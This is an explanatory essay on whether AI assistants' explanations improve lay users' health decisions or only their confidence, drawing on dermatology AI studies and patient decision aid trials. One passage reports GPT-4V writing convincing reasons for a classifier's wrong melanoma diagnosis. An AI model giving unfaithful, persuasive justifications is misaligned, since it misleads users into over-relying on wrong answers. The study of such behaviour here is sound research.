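# Do explanations from AI assistants improve lay users' decisions or only their confidence?

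## What an explanation is supposed to do for a lay user

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually give reasons with their answers. Someone who asks whether a lease is fair or a headache needs treatment gets an answer and a few sentences or paragraphs supporting it. Those reasons are the explanation, whether or not they reflect how the system reached its answer. According to MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, which reports an experiment on skin diagnosis, explanations help people know when to trust a model's prediction. That would be useful to lay users, people without training in the relevant field, because they have few other ways to judge the answer. But reasons also persuade, so they might make people agree with an assistant more often and feel surer of themselves without changing how good their decisions are.

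Many of these decisions concern health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. It found that 34% use chatbots for at least one health reason, and 15% use them to help decide whether to go to a doctor. Nearly all of the health users called the information at least somewhat helpful, but this was their own impression, and the survey had no way of checking what they decided.

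### What the reasons might change

Suppose a man notices that a mole on his arm has darkened over the summer. He sends a photo to an AI assistant and asks whether he needs a doctor. The assistant recommends booking an appointment within two weeks. It explains that the border looks uneven, that one half of the mole differs from the other, and that changes like these can point to melanoma, a skin cancer that doctors treat far more easily when they find it early. Compared with the recommendation alone, this explanation might change what he knows, what he chooses, how sure he is, and how often he follows the assistant's advice.

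His knowledge is whatever he can state correctly afterwards, for example that an uneven border is a warning sign. It includes his perception of risk, which is accurate if he can state the chance of an outcome within a margin set by the researchers. Some people mainly want knowledge. In *More than Decision Support* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026), 25 patients kept diaries of their use of assistants for four weeks. The patients used the assistants to understand medical terms and prepare for talking to clinicians, as well as to make decisions. His choice is what he then does about the mole, though in an experiment this is often only the option he ticks.

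Confidence is how sure the user is that the choice is right. More of it is good only up to a point, because what matters is calibration, the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. If people say they are 90% sure across a series of moles but judge only 60% of them correctly, they are overconfident by 30 points, and an explanation that makes them even more confident does them a disservice. The same explanation could help people who are right 90% of the time but only 60% sure. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) had lay people tell melanomas from harmless moles in photographs. It measured calibration as the correlation between confidence and accuracy. This shows whether higher confidence goes with higher accuracy, but it can miss an error that everyone shares, since the correlation would be perfect even if all participants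 overrated themselves by the same 30 points.

Reliance is how often people follow the AI's answer, counted separately for right and wrong answers. Measuring it takes more than one case, so researchers give people a series of cases whose correct answers the researchers already know, and include some wrong AI answers. Over-reliance is following the AI's answer when it is wrong. Discernment is the share of right AI answers that a person accepts minus the share of wrong ones they accept. Someone who accepts every answer or rejects every answer has a discernment of zero.

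People can become more accurate by relying more on an assistant or by getting better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, so the two are easy to confuse. Suppose the only possible answers are "melanoma" and "harmless", so that anyone who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one. In the invented figures below, explanations make people 15 points more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong.

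| | Answer alone | Answer with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 70% | 85% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 50% | 65% |
| Discernment | 20 points | 20 points |
| Correct decisions if the AI is right 80% of the time | 66% | 75% |
| Correct decisions if the AI is right 40% of the time | 58% | 55% |

These people have learned nothing from the reasons about which answers to accept. Their accuracy still rises by nine points with the better system, because they agree more often with one that is usually right, but it falls with the worse system. Deferring to a reliable assistant can be sensible for someone who cannot judge a mole, and the nine points are a real gain. But a label reading "this system is usually right" might have produced the same gain, and an experimenter who reported only overall accuracy would give the explanation too much credit.

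People can also know more without making better decisions. Sayres and Liu (2026), in *Research into how AI can help users understand skin conditions*, describe a Google study in which 2,345 people looked at other patients' skin problems and imagined the problems were their own. Some searched the web as usual. Others used an AI tool that matched the photographs to between three and seven possible conditions, with textbook images and details of symptoms and treatments. In the AI group, 23% named the condition correctly, against 8% of those who searched as usual, and the AI group was also more confident in its guesses. But it was not statistically significantly better at choosing the right next step, such as a home remedy or an urgent visit. The AI group was slightly more likely to choose a step less urgent than a dermatologist would (30% against 27%).

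Errors by the AI account for only part of this. A third group used the same tool, but without their knowledge, a panel of dermatologists supplied the suggestions instead of the AI. This group named 36% of the conditions correctly, but chose the right next step 63.5% of the time, against 60% for ordinary search. Sayres and Liu suspect that the information was too general because dermatologists had written it for each condition, and it did not reflect how severe the particular case was. If so, people learned something true that was not quite what they needed to choose the next step. The study compares two ways of looking things up, so it cannot isolate the effect of the reasons, but it does give grounds for not judging decisions by quiz scores or confidence ratings.

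Conversely, the man with the mole can make a good choice without learning anything about moles, if he skips the reasons and books the appointment because the reply recommended it.

### Two meanings of a better decision

A decision is checkable if it has a right answer that researchers can score it against. Whether his mole is a melanoma is checkable because a pathologist can settle it with a microscope. Whether he should see a doctor is checkable less directly, if we accept dermatologists' judgement as the standard, as the researchers did in the Google study. For decisions like these, a better decision is a correct one, and an explanation has helped if people get more cases right because of it.

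Now suppose the doctor finds the mole harmless and offers to remove it anyway. The patient would be trading a mole he dislikes for a scar and perhaps a bill, and no medical test can determine whether that is worthwhile. This is a preference-sensitive decision, meaning that the best option depends on what the person values. *The Meaning of Screening*, a study of an educational game about prenatal testing for chromosome abnormalities, describes such decisions as having no "correct" medical option. Here a better decision has to mean an informed choice, made with adequate knowledge and in line with the person's values. Two patients can read the same explanation, make opposite choices, and both choose well. So a change in how many people pick an option is not, by itself, evidence that their decisions got better or worse.

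In decisions of this kind, discernment still applies to the facts in a reply, which can be false, but not to the recommendation itself. "Have it removed" is neither right nor wrong until someone knows how much the man minds a scar. A recommendation made without asking him assumes how much he minds, and fluent reasons may make that assumption harder to spot.

Many real decisions depend on both facts that can be checked, such as the chance that something is true, and personal preference. Told the same small chance of melanoma, one person will pay for an appointment for peace of mind and another will wait a month and look again. How large the chance must be to justify the trouble and expense is partly up to them.

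### The explanations people actually see

Lay users meet explanations in several forms, and the software produces them in quite different ways.

- Reasons written after the answer. A language model generates text piece by piece, each piece depending on what precedes it, so once a verdict stands at the top of a reply the model tends to continue with reasons that fit it.
- A summary of the model's reasoning. Many current models produce a long working text before they answer, and the user sees a shortened version of it, which a model has usually written.
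- Cited sources. The system runs a search and adds passages from the pages it finds to the model's input, and the model then writes an answer with links to those pages.
- Highlighted features. A program calculates which parts of an image contributed most to a prediction and lays them over the picture as a heat map.
- Similar cases. A program converts each image into a list of numbers and retrieves the stored images whose numbers lie closest to those of the new one.

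Xu and colleagues used three of these, and their methods show how loosely an explanation can be connected to the answer it accompanies. An image classifier that they had trained decided whether a picture showed melanoma or a harmless mole. They then gave its decision to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process images, and asked only for reasons. When the classifier was wrong, GPT-4V wrote reasons for the wrong diagnosis. For one harmless but irregular mole, these included the sentence "The shape of one half does not match the other half". The similar images were also biased, because they all had the same label as the prediction. A participant who saw a wrong "melanoma" prediction therefore saw real melanomas beside it, but no similar-looking harmless moles.

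An explanation is faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. There is some basis for calling the heat maps in this experiment faithful, since the researchers computed them from the classifier, but no basis for calling GPT-4V's reasons faithful, because a different system made the decision. Faithfulness is less clear for an ordinary assistant. The same model typically writes both the answer and the reasons, but a reader cannot tell from the wording how closely the two are connected.

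Faithfulness is also separate from usefulness. The man with the mole wants to know whether to see a doctor. Reasons that played no part in producing the recommendation could still help him decide, if they are true of his mole and relevant to whether it is dangerous. A perfectly faithful heat map, however, might mean nothing to him.

### Why patient decision aids are a useful comparison

Long before chatbots, patients facing difficult medical choices needed explanations they could follow, and researchers wanted to know whether these helped. A patient decision aid is a leaflet, video or web tool that states a health decision, sets out the options with their benefits and harms, and helps people clarify what matters to them. Graham, Logan and colleagues (2007), in *Physicians' intentions and use of three patient decision aids*, studied aids on hormone replacement therapy, on feeding tubes for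 older people with cognitive impairment, and on mechanical ventilation at the end of life for people with chronic lung disease. Such aids include probabilities and scientific uncertainties, and describe the options in enough detail for patients to imagine the physical, emotional and social effects and judge which they care about most.

The 2024 edition of *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* covers 209 studies with 107,698 participants. It is a review from Cochrane, a network that pools the results of medical trials. The trials are relevant to AI explanations partly because they test explanatory material on lay people by random assignment, so a difference between the groups is likely to come from the material. The researchers also measure knowledge and accurate risk perception separately from decisional conflict, which is a person's reported uncertainty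 about a choice, including feeling uninformed, unclear about values or unsupported. Readers can therefore tell whether people became better informed, came to feel better informed, or both.

The comparison has a serious weakness because a decision aid recommends nothing. The International Patient Decision Aid Standards Collaboration, which publishes quality criteria for the aids, states explicitly that they do not advise people to choose one option over another, and that they prepare patients for a decision with their practitioner. An assistant usually recommends something, and often no practitioner is present. Over-reliance as defined above cannot occur without a recommendation to follow. The decision aid trials can therefore provide evidence on knowledge, risk perception and feelings of certainty, but not on discernment.

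An aid is also a fixed text that experts can check before any patient reads it. Stacey, Volk and colleagues (2025) warn in *International Patient Decision Aid Standards Update (IPDAS 5.0)* that a badly made aid can bias patients and lead them to poor decisions. Checking is not foolproof. When Graham and colleagues asked Canadian physicians to assess the three aids, 86% agreed that the evidence was unbiased, but only 56% of the family physicians thought the aid on hormone therapy was up to date. An assistant writes a new text for each person, and nobody checks it before the person reads it. The text may be wrong, and the next person to ask about a mole may get different reasons. A trial of a decision aid tests the same text that later patients will read, whereas a trial of an assistant tests a sample of its replies, from a model that the company may since have replaced.

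The comparison groups differ as well. According to Cochrane's *Decision aids help people who are facing health treatment or screening decisions*, the trials compared the aids with usual care, which could be general patient information or nothing at all. That is the right test of whether explanatory material is better than little or none. To learn what an explanation adds to an assistant's recommendation, researchers need a comparison group that sees the same recommendation without the explanation, called an answer-alone condition.

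## What randomized trials of patient decision aids found

*Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, a Cochrane review, covers 209 trials of patient decision aids for 71 decisions, from whether to start insulin to whether to replace a joint. The most common topics were heart and circulation treatments (22 trials) and screening for bowel cancer (17), prostate cancer (15) and breast cancer (12). The control groups received usual care, which could mean general information, a risk assessment, a summary of clinical guidelines, material on an unrelated subject or nothing.

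### How much the aids changed

The reviewers pooled the results for each outcome and rated how certain they were of each pooled figure.

| Outcome | With an aid, compared with usual care | Trials (people) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 11.90 points higher | 107 (25,492) | High |
| Accurate risk perception | 1.94 times as likely | 25 (7,796) | High |
| Feeling uninformed, out of 100 | 10.02 points lower | 58 (12,104) | High |
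| Feeling unclear about values, out of 100 | 7.86 points lower | 55 (11,880) | High |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as likely | 21 (4,348) | High |
| Choice that matches informed values | 1.75 times as likely | 21 (9,377) | Moderate |
| Regret about the decision | No difference | 22 (3,707) | High |

An average gain of 11.90 points is a little more than one extra right answer on a ten-question test. Because there were so many trials, the 95% confidence interval is narrow, from 10.60 to 13.19 points.

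Decision aids nearly doubled the share of people who perceived risks accurately, but the absolute gain depends on how many would do so with usual care. If 30 of every 100 people with usual care could state the chance of an outcome correctly, an aid would raise that to about 58. If only 10 could, an aid would raise it to about 19, and most people would still be wrong.

People also felt better informed and clearer about what they wanted. Scores for feeling uninformed fell by 10 points and knowledge scores rose by 12. Because the first scale measures feelings and the second counts right answers, the similar figures do not show that people's sense of being informed grew as much as their knowledge.

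For a preference-sensitive decision, the outcome closest to a better decision is a choice that matches the patient's informed values. People with a decision aid were 1.75 times as likely to make such a choice as people without one. According to Cochrane's plain-language summary, *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*, the certainty of this result is only moderate because few of the trials reported this outcome. Of the 209 trials, 21 did.

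It is harder to tell whether the aids made people more confident. The reviewers listed confidence in decision-making as a secondary outcome, but their main results include no figure for it. Cochrane says in *Transforming healthcare*, a news item about the review, that patients feel more confident in their choices, but it gives no figure there either. Lower decisional conflict is a poor substitute for a measure of confidence, because someone can feel well informed about a choice and still doubt that it is right. We have to look at individual trials for a direct measurement.

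### A bowel screening aid for people with little schooling

Smith, Trevena and colleagues, in *A decision aid to support informed choices about bowel cancer screening* (2010), tested an aid on 572 Australians aged 55 to 64 who lived in disadvantaged areas and had at most four years of high school or a trade certificate. They were deciding whether to do a faecal occult blood test, which detects traces of blood in the stool that can come from bowel cancer. Everyone received a test kit by post. The control group also received the national screening programme's 20-page booklet. The others received a DVD and a 33-page booklet in simpler language, and about half of them also got a list of questions to ask a doctor. The list made no significant difference, so the researchers combined the groups with and without it.

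The booklets differed most in their numbers. According to the government booklet, regular testing can cut the risk of dying from bowel cancer by up to one third. The aid instead used 1,000 ovals to show what happens to 1,000 people who take the test every two years for ten years. It showed how many die of bowel cancer with and without screening, how many have a false alarm, and how many cancers the test misses. By these figures, screening prevents a few deaths per 1,000 people and causes a few hundred false alarms. The aid also had a worksheet to help readers work out what mattered to them.

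Two weeks later, interviewers phoned the participants to assess their knowledge and ask about their attitudes and feelings. After three months, the researchers checked laboratory records to see who had completed the test. They counted a choice as informed if the person scored at least 6 out of 12 on knowledge and acted in line with their attitude to the test.

| | Decision aid | Government booklet |
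|---|---|---|
| Passed the knowledge test | 56% | 19% |
| Felt fully informed | 65% | 52% |
| Found the material helpful | 96% | 97% |
| Average confidence score | 4.67 | 4.61 |
| Made an informed choice | 34% | 12% |
| Completed the screening test | 59% | 75% |

The aid group outscored the control group only on the numerical questions, averaging 2.93 out of 8 against 0.58, so even people with the aid missed most of the marks on average. Both groups scored about 3.5 out of 4 on the basic ideas, such as that the test can give a false alarm.

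Nearly everyone found their own booklet helpful, so asking only about helpfulness would have made the two booklets seem equally good. The small difference in confidence between the groups was not statistically significant. In the control group, 52% felt fully informed but only 19% passed the test, a gap of 33 points. In the aid group, the gap was 9 points. These gaps depend on a pass mark that the researchers chose, and the people who felt informed were not necessarily the ones who passed. Still, the aid seems to have brought people's sense of being informed closer to their actual knowledge without making them more confident.

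The aid also reduced uptake by 16 percentage points. Smith and colleagues think this happened because people had learned how small the personal benefit of screening was. The detailed results partly support this explanation. Informed refusals, by people who knew enough and had a less favourable attitude to the test, rose from 1% in the control group to 13% in the aid group. Informed acceptances also rose, from 11% to 20%. The largest change was in the share of people who had a favourable attitude to the test and completed it without knowing enough about it, which fell from 41% to 15%.

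In *Decision aids and uptake of screening*, an editorial on the trial, Bekker (2010) is less positive about the result. Bekker suspects that the aid gave the risks so much space that they drew attention away from the value of preventing cancer. The extra thinking may also have put people off a test that many find distasteful. Because there is good evidence that the test reduces deaths from bowel cancer, Bekker favours "informed uptake", meaning material that describes benefits and risks clearly but encourages people to take the test.

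This trial cannot settle the disagreement because neither booklet is a neutral baseline. People tend to overestimate a benefit when it is given as a relative reduction such as "one third", so the government booklet may have encouraged testing as much as the aid discouraged it. Leaving out an option can also influence people's choices. Smith and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which a video raised screening from 23% to 37%. The video offered a choice between several tests but apparently did not present having no test as an option.

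### Telling women about overdetection

Hersch, Barratt and colleagues, in *Use of a decision aid including information on overdetection* (2015), came closer to isolating the effect of a single piece of information. Overdetection is when breast screening finds a cancer that would never have caused harm, which can lead to unnecessary treatment. The researchers randomly assigned 879 Australian women aged 48 to 50 to one of two decision aids. Both covered the deaths that screening prevents and the false alarms it causes, but only one covered overdetection. Neither the women nor the interviewers knew which version each woman had.

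About three weeks later, 29% of the women with the fuller version had adequate knowledge, against 17% of the others, and 24% made an informed choice, against 15%. When the researchers counted only understanding of the ideas and ignored the numbers, the figures were 50% and 19%. Fewer women with the fuller version intended to go for screening, 74% against 87% in the control group.

So far these results resemble those of the bowel trial, but the women's behaviour turned out differently. *Informing women about overdetection in breast cancer screening* reports that after two years, 55.1% of the women given the fuller version and 56.0% of the controls had gone for screening. The difference in intentions did not appear in attendance, although the difference in understanding remained (34.4% against 20.1% had an adequate grasp of the ideas). In both groups, far fewer women went than had said they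 would. This matters for the main result too, because Hersch and colleagues counted a choice as informed if a woman's attitudes matched her intentions, whereas Smith and colleagues measured what people did.

A trial in six Italian regional screening programmes had a similar outcome. In *A dynamic web-based decision aid to improve informed choice*, women received either a web-based aid or a standard web brochure with their first invitation to breast screening. Of the women given the aid, 43.9% made an informed choice, compared with 36.9% of those given the brochure. Awareness of overdetection was also higher with the aid (38.3% versus 25.2%), while attendance was nearly the same (84% versus 83%). However, only 1,001 of the 2,119 women completed the study, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject.

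Telling people unwelcome facts about a test therefore need not put them off it, though it did put some people off in the bowel trial. Smith and colleagues suggest this may be because bowel screening was still new in Australia and people had less settled views about it than about older programmes. That would fit the breast screening results, but it is an after-the-fact guess. In any case, if a balanced text corrects an exaggerated idea of the benefit, some people ought to change their minds.

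Even with an aid, most participants in all three trials did not make an informed choice.

### Reading alone and talking with a doctor

People often decide about screening by themselves at home, where the kits and invitations arrive. *Effectiveness of shared decision making strategies for stroke prevention* (Ozanne, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) studied a decision that patients make with a clinician, about how to prevent strokes when they have atrial fibrillation. This irregular heartbeat makes a stroke four to five times as likely. Anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots, reduce the risk but can cause major bleeding. At six US medical centres, the researchers randomly assigned patients to use an online aid before their appointment or not, and clinicians to use a similar tool during the appointment or not. The analysis included 1,117 patients across the four resulting groups.

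| | Knowledge questions answered correctly | Decisional conflict, out of 100 | Quality of shared decision-making, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 76% | 25.8 | 31.6 |
| Aid before the appointment | 84% | 23.2 | 35.4 |
| Aid during the appointment | 82% | 20.0 | 44.5 |
| Both aids | 84% | 19.5 | 43.7 |

The consultation tool did well in the last column, as expected, because observers scored that column from the consultations themselves. In the other two columns, patients who only had the aid before the appointment knew as much as those who had both aids, but their decisional conflict was 3.7 points higher. It was 2.6 points lower than with usual care, but this difference was not statistically significant. Reading was enough to inform these patients, but most of the reduction in uncertainty seems to have come from going through the material with a clinician.

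This may understate how much an aid can help someone facing a new choice. About 71% of the patients had already taken an anticoagulant for more than two months, so many of them had little uncertainty left. Someone who asks an AI assistant about such a drug is most like the patients who read the aid beforehand, except that the assistant can answer further questions.

The aids improved patients' knowledge but had little effect on their treatment choices. In each group, 64% to 70% of patients chose one of the newer anticoagulants, and the average visit took 20 to 22 minutes. The similar choices don't necessarily count against the aids, since a well-informed patient may have good reason to choose the same drug they would have chosen without one.

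*Effects of Decision Aids on Decision Knowledge, Conflict, and Satisfaction* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 30 trials with 4,303 cancer patients, also found a larger effect on what patients knew than on how they felt about their decisions. Because the trials used 13 different knowledge tests, the effects are given in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. Knowledge rose by 0.91 standard deviations and decisional conflict fell by 0.23, which would be about 17 points and 5 points if scores were spread as they were among Ozanne's usual-care patients. Satisfaction did not improve, but results varied so much across the nine trials that measured it that a moderate effect in either direction remains possible.

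The exact size of the knowledge gain is unreliable. Results varied greatly between trials, and almost none of the variation looks like chance (I² = 95%). Web-based aids had an average effect of 2.43 standard deviations, which would be extraordinary for any teaching material, compared with 0.47 for brochures. A statistical check also suggested that trials with disappointing results were missing from the literature. Chen and colleagues tried to correct for this by adding 15 hypothetical trials to the 15 real ones, but the confidence interval barely changed, which makes it doubtful that the correction worked. They rate the certainty of the evidence on knowledge as low, well below Cochrane's rating for decision aids in general.

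### How much weight the trials can bear

When usual care consists of nothing, an aid can easily do better, but the trial cannot show whether its special features, such as a worksheet on values, helped or whether any clear leaflet would have worked as well. Bekker points out that researchers still need evidence on which components have which effects. A health service deciding whether to hand out aids does need to compare them with usual care, because that is what its patients really get. But this comparison makes the pooled gain of 11.90 points a poor guide to how aids compare with other good material. In the two breast screening trials, where the control groups received proper information, informed choices rose by only 9 and 7 percentage points.

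The tests can also favour the aids. In the bowel trial, 8 of the 12 marks were for numerical knowledge, mostly of a kind that the aid supplied and the government booklet did not, so the control group could hardly have done well. Smith and colleagues reasonably based the questions on guidance from the UK's General Medical Council about what people should understand before screening. If people ought to know how common false alarms are, a booklet that omits this leaves them uninformed. But the result shows only that people can learn numbers from a text that contains them.

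Blinding is a more general problem, because participants can usually tell when they have received something special. The Cochrane reviewers could not judge the blinding in 161 of the 209 trials because reporting was inadequate, and they found a high risk of bias on at least one point in 34 trials. In the cancer trials, Chen and colleagues were most concerned that patients knew which group they were in when they filled in questionnaires. Knowing this threatens the results on feelings more than those on knowledge. Someone who has worked through a booklet may report feeling well informed out of politeness, but being polite would not help them recall how many people in 1,000 have a false alarm. Hersch and colleagues avoided the problem by giving both groups an aid, and knowledge still improved.

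The effects also vary widely from one aid to another. Smith and colleagues mention two earlier screening aids; one raised informed choices from 2% to 10%, and the other from 49% to 74%. A narrow confidence interval around a pooled figure means that researchers know the average well, but the next aid may still do much better or worse. However, the Cochrane reviewers found effects in the same direction in the 105 trials from the previous edition and the 104 newer ones. Dawn Stacey, who leads the review, told Cochrane that the evidence has only grown stronger over time. This consistency is a good reason to think that carefully made aids generally inform people, but it offers much less assurance about a particular untested text.

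The Cochrane reviewers looked for preference-linked health outcomes, those that bear on what patients care about, but their main results include no figure for these. *Do decision aids improve clinical practice?*, a journal summary of the review, says the evidence on whether people stick to their chosen option is inadequate. According to Smith and colleagues, almost all the trials, including their own, measure only short-term effects on decision-making.

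*Effect of Shared Decision-Making for Stroke Prevention on Treatment Adherence* (Noseworthy, Branda and colleagues, 2022) is one exception. The researchers enrolled 922 patients with atrial fibrillation, some of whose clinicians used a conversation tool during the appointment, and checked medical and pharmacy records ten months later. Among patients prescribed an anticoagulant, 78% in the tool group filled the prescription, against 81% with usual care. Strokes, major bleeds or deaths occurred in 13% of patients in the tool group and 14% with usual care. There were too few of these events for a useful statistical comparison, and the researchers counted the same events for every patient, whatever each cared about most. But they had hoped that better conversations would lead patients to take their drugs more reliably and so have better outcomes, and they found no sign of this.

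Noseworthy and colleagues conclude that guidelines should be more careful about recommending shared decision-making as a way to get more people to take effective drugs, but they do not extend this caution to its use for patient-centred care. Many defenders of decision aids would accept this conclusion, since they think patients are entitled to understand their options whether or not it makes them healthier. Bekker, however, thinks deaths from bowel cancer matter too much to set aside. The trials can show how well an aid informs people, but not how to weigh that against a fall in the use of a test that saves lives.

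It is also uncertain how far the results apply outside the trials. *Decision aids to help older people make health decisions* (van Weert, van Munster and colleagues, 2016) found similar benefits for people over 65, but the average age in most of its studies was between 65 and 70, so it had little evidence about the very old. Most of Ozanne's patients had a college degree. Smith and colleagues recruited people with little education, but phoned everyone before and after sending the material, which they acknowledge may have made people feel obliged to read it. About three quarters of participants reported reading their whole booklet, which may be more than a health service can expect if it only posts the booklet. Even in the trial, fewer than half of the people with the aid watched the DVD, and only one person used the list of questions to talk to a doctor.

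## How the trials measure being informed and feeling informed

Researchers who test decision aids measure what people know with a quiz, and how informed they feel by asking them to agree or disagree with statements about themselves. Both results usually appear as scores from 0 to 100, which makes them look more alike than they are.

### Testing what people know

Most knowledge tests are short. Lust, Bronsgeest and colleagues (2023), in *Informed choice and routinization of the second-trimester anomaly scan*, gave pregnant women in the Netherlands six statements about an ultrasound scan for physical abnormalities in the fetus. The women could answer "true", "false" or "I do not know". "I do not know" counted as wrong, and at least four correct answers counted as good knowledge. Someone guessing "true" or "false" at random would reach that score about a third of the time. Schumacher, Hanlon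 and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of a web‐based breast cancer surgery decision aid on knowledge*, used five questions, each worth 20 points out of 100. One was about how the risk of the cancer returning differs between removing the lump and removing the whole breast.

A knowledge score depends a good deal on who wrote the test, so a group that averages 70 on an easy quiz may know less than a group that averages 50 on a hard one.

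Scores for risk perception depend on the margin of error that researchers allow. Suppose a drug causes nausea in 20 of every 100 people and the margin is 5. Any answer from 15 to 25 then counts as accurate, while 30 and 90 count as equally wrong. Asking about risks separately can detect improvements that a general quiz misses. *Providing information about options in patient decision aids* (Feldman-Stewart, O'Brien and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial in which a more detailed aid did not raise overall knowledge scores but gave people a more accurate idea of the risks that mattered most to the decision.

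### The Decisional Conflict Scale

Trials usually measure how people feel about a decision with the Decisional Conflict Scale. *User Manual* (O'Connor, 1993) groups the scale's 16 statements into five subscales.

| Subscale | Statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | 3 | "I know the benefits of each option." |
| Values clarity | 3 | "I am clear about which benefits matter most to me." |
| Support | 3 | "I am choosing without pressure from others." |
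| Uncertainty | 3 | "I feel sure about what to choose." |
| Effective decision | 4 | "I am satisfied with my decision." |

Each answer scores from 0 ("strongly agree") to 4 ("strongly disagree"). Researchers add up the points, divide by 16 and multiply by 25, which gives a total from 0 (no conflict) to 100 (extreme conflict). They score each subscale the same way, but divide by the number of statements in that subscale.

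According to O'Connor, people who score below 25 tend to carry out their decisions, while people who score above 37.5 tend to delay or feel unsure about going ahead. Someone who ticks "agree" for all 16 statements scores exactly 25. Someone who ticks "agree" for eight and "neither agree nor disagree" for the other eight scores 37.5, so a person can be rated as highly conflicted without disagreeing with any statement.

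None of the statements has a correct answer. A person who strongly agrees with "I know the risks and side effects of each option" gets 0 points, the best possible score, whether or not they can name any of those risks. O'Connor labels the two ends of the effective decision subscale "good decision" and "bad decision", but its four statements only measure whether people feel informed, feel satisfied, feel that the choice reflects what matters to them, and expect to stick with it. The scale is reliable in the technical sense that people answer it consistently, but they can do so even when they are wrong about how much they know.

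The Decisional Conflict Scale has shorter versions, including a ten-question version for people who have difficulty reading and a four-question one for everyday use in clinics. In the original version, only people who have already made the decision answer the effective decision items, according to *Item response theory analysis and properties of decisional conflict scales*.

### Informed choice, values and regret

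The Multidimensional Measure of Informed Choice combines knowledge with values. *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care* (Sprosen, Re and colleagues, 2026) describes the original version, for screening tests. People answer eight multiple-choice questions, rate their attitude to the test on four seven-point scales, and then take or decline the test. A choice is informed if the person scores above 4 on knowledge and acts in line with their attitude.

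The measure sorts people into categories, and researchers disagree about where some people belong. Lust and colleagues left out 63 women with a neutral attitude to the scan, because a neutral attitude does not clearly match either choice. *Informed choice about breast cancer prevention*, a trial of an online aid about drugs that lower the risk of breast cancer, counted well-informed women with neutral attitudes and neutral intentions as having made informed decisions. Researchers have also criticized the original measure for ignoring whether people thought about the choice, so Lust and colleagues added six statements about weighing the pros and cons, with a pass mark of 18 out of 30.

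Values concordance is the match between what people care about and what they choose. Some researchers identify the option that best fits a person's priorities and check whether the person chose it. Others test statistically whether priorities predict choices across a group, which cannot show whether any particular person chose well. Either way, a match means little if the person is misinformed. Someone who greatly overestimates the benefit of a test will probably have a favourable attitude to it, take it, and count as acting on their values.

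Trials measure regret after the decision by asking people to rate five statements about it, such as whether it was right and whether they would make it again. *Decisional Regret in Female Oncofertility Decision Making* explains that people may regret a choice because they feel they made it badly or because another choice would have turned out better. Regret therefore depends partly on luck. It is also usually low, averaging 16.5 out of 100 across 44 studies in *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict*, so an aid has little room to reduce it. That may be one reason the Cochrane reviewers found no effect on regret.

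### Scoring a confident but misinformed person

Suppose Rosa, who is 58, receives a bowel screening kit in the post. She believes that it never gives a false alarm and that regular testing saves 300 of every 1,000 people from dying of bowel cancer, but in this invented example the true figure is 3. She uses the kit straight away and feels good about it.

| Measure | Rosa's answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
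| Knowledge | 3 of 8 correct | Poor |
| Risk perception | 300 in 1,000, when the truth is 3 | Inaccurate |
| Decisional Conflict Scale | "Strongly agree" 12 times, "agree" 4 times | 4 ÷ 16 × 25 = 6.25, low conflict |
| Attitude and action | 26 of 28 points in favour, uses the kit | Consistent |
| Informed choice | Poor knowledge, consistent action | Uninformed |
| Regret after a month | None | 0 out of 100 |

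Rosa does well on every measure that does not check her beliefs against the facts. If a false alarm later leads to an unpleasant examination, she may regret her decision more, though this does not change how well she made it.

### When knowledge and feelings differ

The pooled trial results don't show how common people like Rosa are. Feldman-Stewart and colleagues reported an earlier meta-analysis in which decision aids raised knowledge by 14 points out of 100 (26 trials) and lowered feelings of being uninformed by 7 points (16 trials). As with the Cochrane results, the two figures can't be compared point for point, and here they also come from different sets of trials. Knowledge and feelings could also both improve on average even if the people who came to feel informed were not the ones who learned the most.

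The same review compared simple aids with more detailed ones. More detail usually helped a little, raising knowledge by a further 5 points and lowering feelings of being uninformed by 3. The clearest exception was a trial for people with limited literacy, apparently the Australian bowel screening trial by Smith and colleagues, in which the simpler material did better on both measures. Feldman-Stewart and colleagues class that simpler aid as having less information than the government booklet, but it also had the extra numbers, so the trial does not show that giving people less information improves their knowledge.

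To find people like Rosa, researchers have to compare how informed each person feels with what that person knows. *Perceived versus actual understanding of combination therapies and biomarker-driven treatment* (Fricke, Garau and colleagues, 2026) came close to this with an online survey of European cancer patients, survivors and carers. Of the 985 people who answered both questions, about 26% felt they had received enough information about treatment options but reported that their oncologist had never discussed combining treatments. People who felt informed were more likely to have had such a discussion, so the feeling had some value as a guide. But the survey was anonymous, so the answers could not be checked against medical records, and for some patients a combination may never have been a sensible option. Respondents were also more aware of benefits than of harms. Among those who could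 name only one or the other, 195 named a benefit of combined treatment and 55 named a harm.

Schumacher and colleagues tested patients' knowledge and also measured how informed they felt. Ten US clinics began with usual care and switched, at randomly assigned times, to emailing a web-based aid to women with breast cancer before they met their surgeon. After statistical adjustment, women in the aid group felt 1.36 points more informed on a scale from 0 to 10. They did not score significantly higher on the knowledge test (69.6% correct against 66.1%), although the adjusted estimate is compatible with anything from a loss of about 6 percentage points to a gain of 11.

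Only 44% of the women in the aid group had looked at the aid, which could easily explain why they learned so little from it. This low use makes the aid's effect on how informed they felt harder to explain, especially since the effect remained after the researchers adjusted for whether women had reviewed any information. Perhaps being offered a website is reassuring. Timing may also matter, because the women rated how informed they felt just before they saw the surgeon but took the knowledge test afterwards, and the surgeon might have taught both groups the same facts in between. The trial therefore can't show that the aid gave women a false sense of knowledge. However, in analyses that adjusted for education and for reviewing information, Black women scored about 6.5 points lower than white women on the test while rating themselves about one point more informed. A clinic that relied on the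 ratings would have overlooked some of the patients who most needed a better explanation.

Schumacher and colleagues see some value in feeling informed, because it may make a patient more willing to speak up in front of a surgeon. That is plausible, and the surgeon can correct a false belief the patient voices. Feeling informed would be less useful to someone deciding alone.

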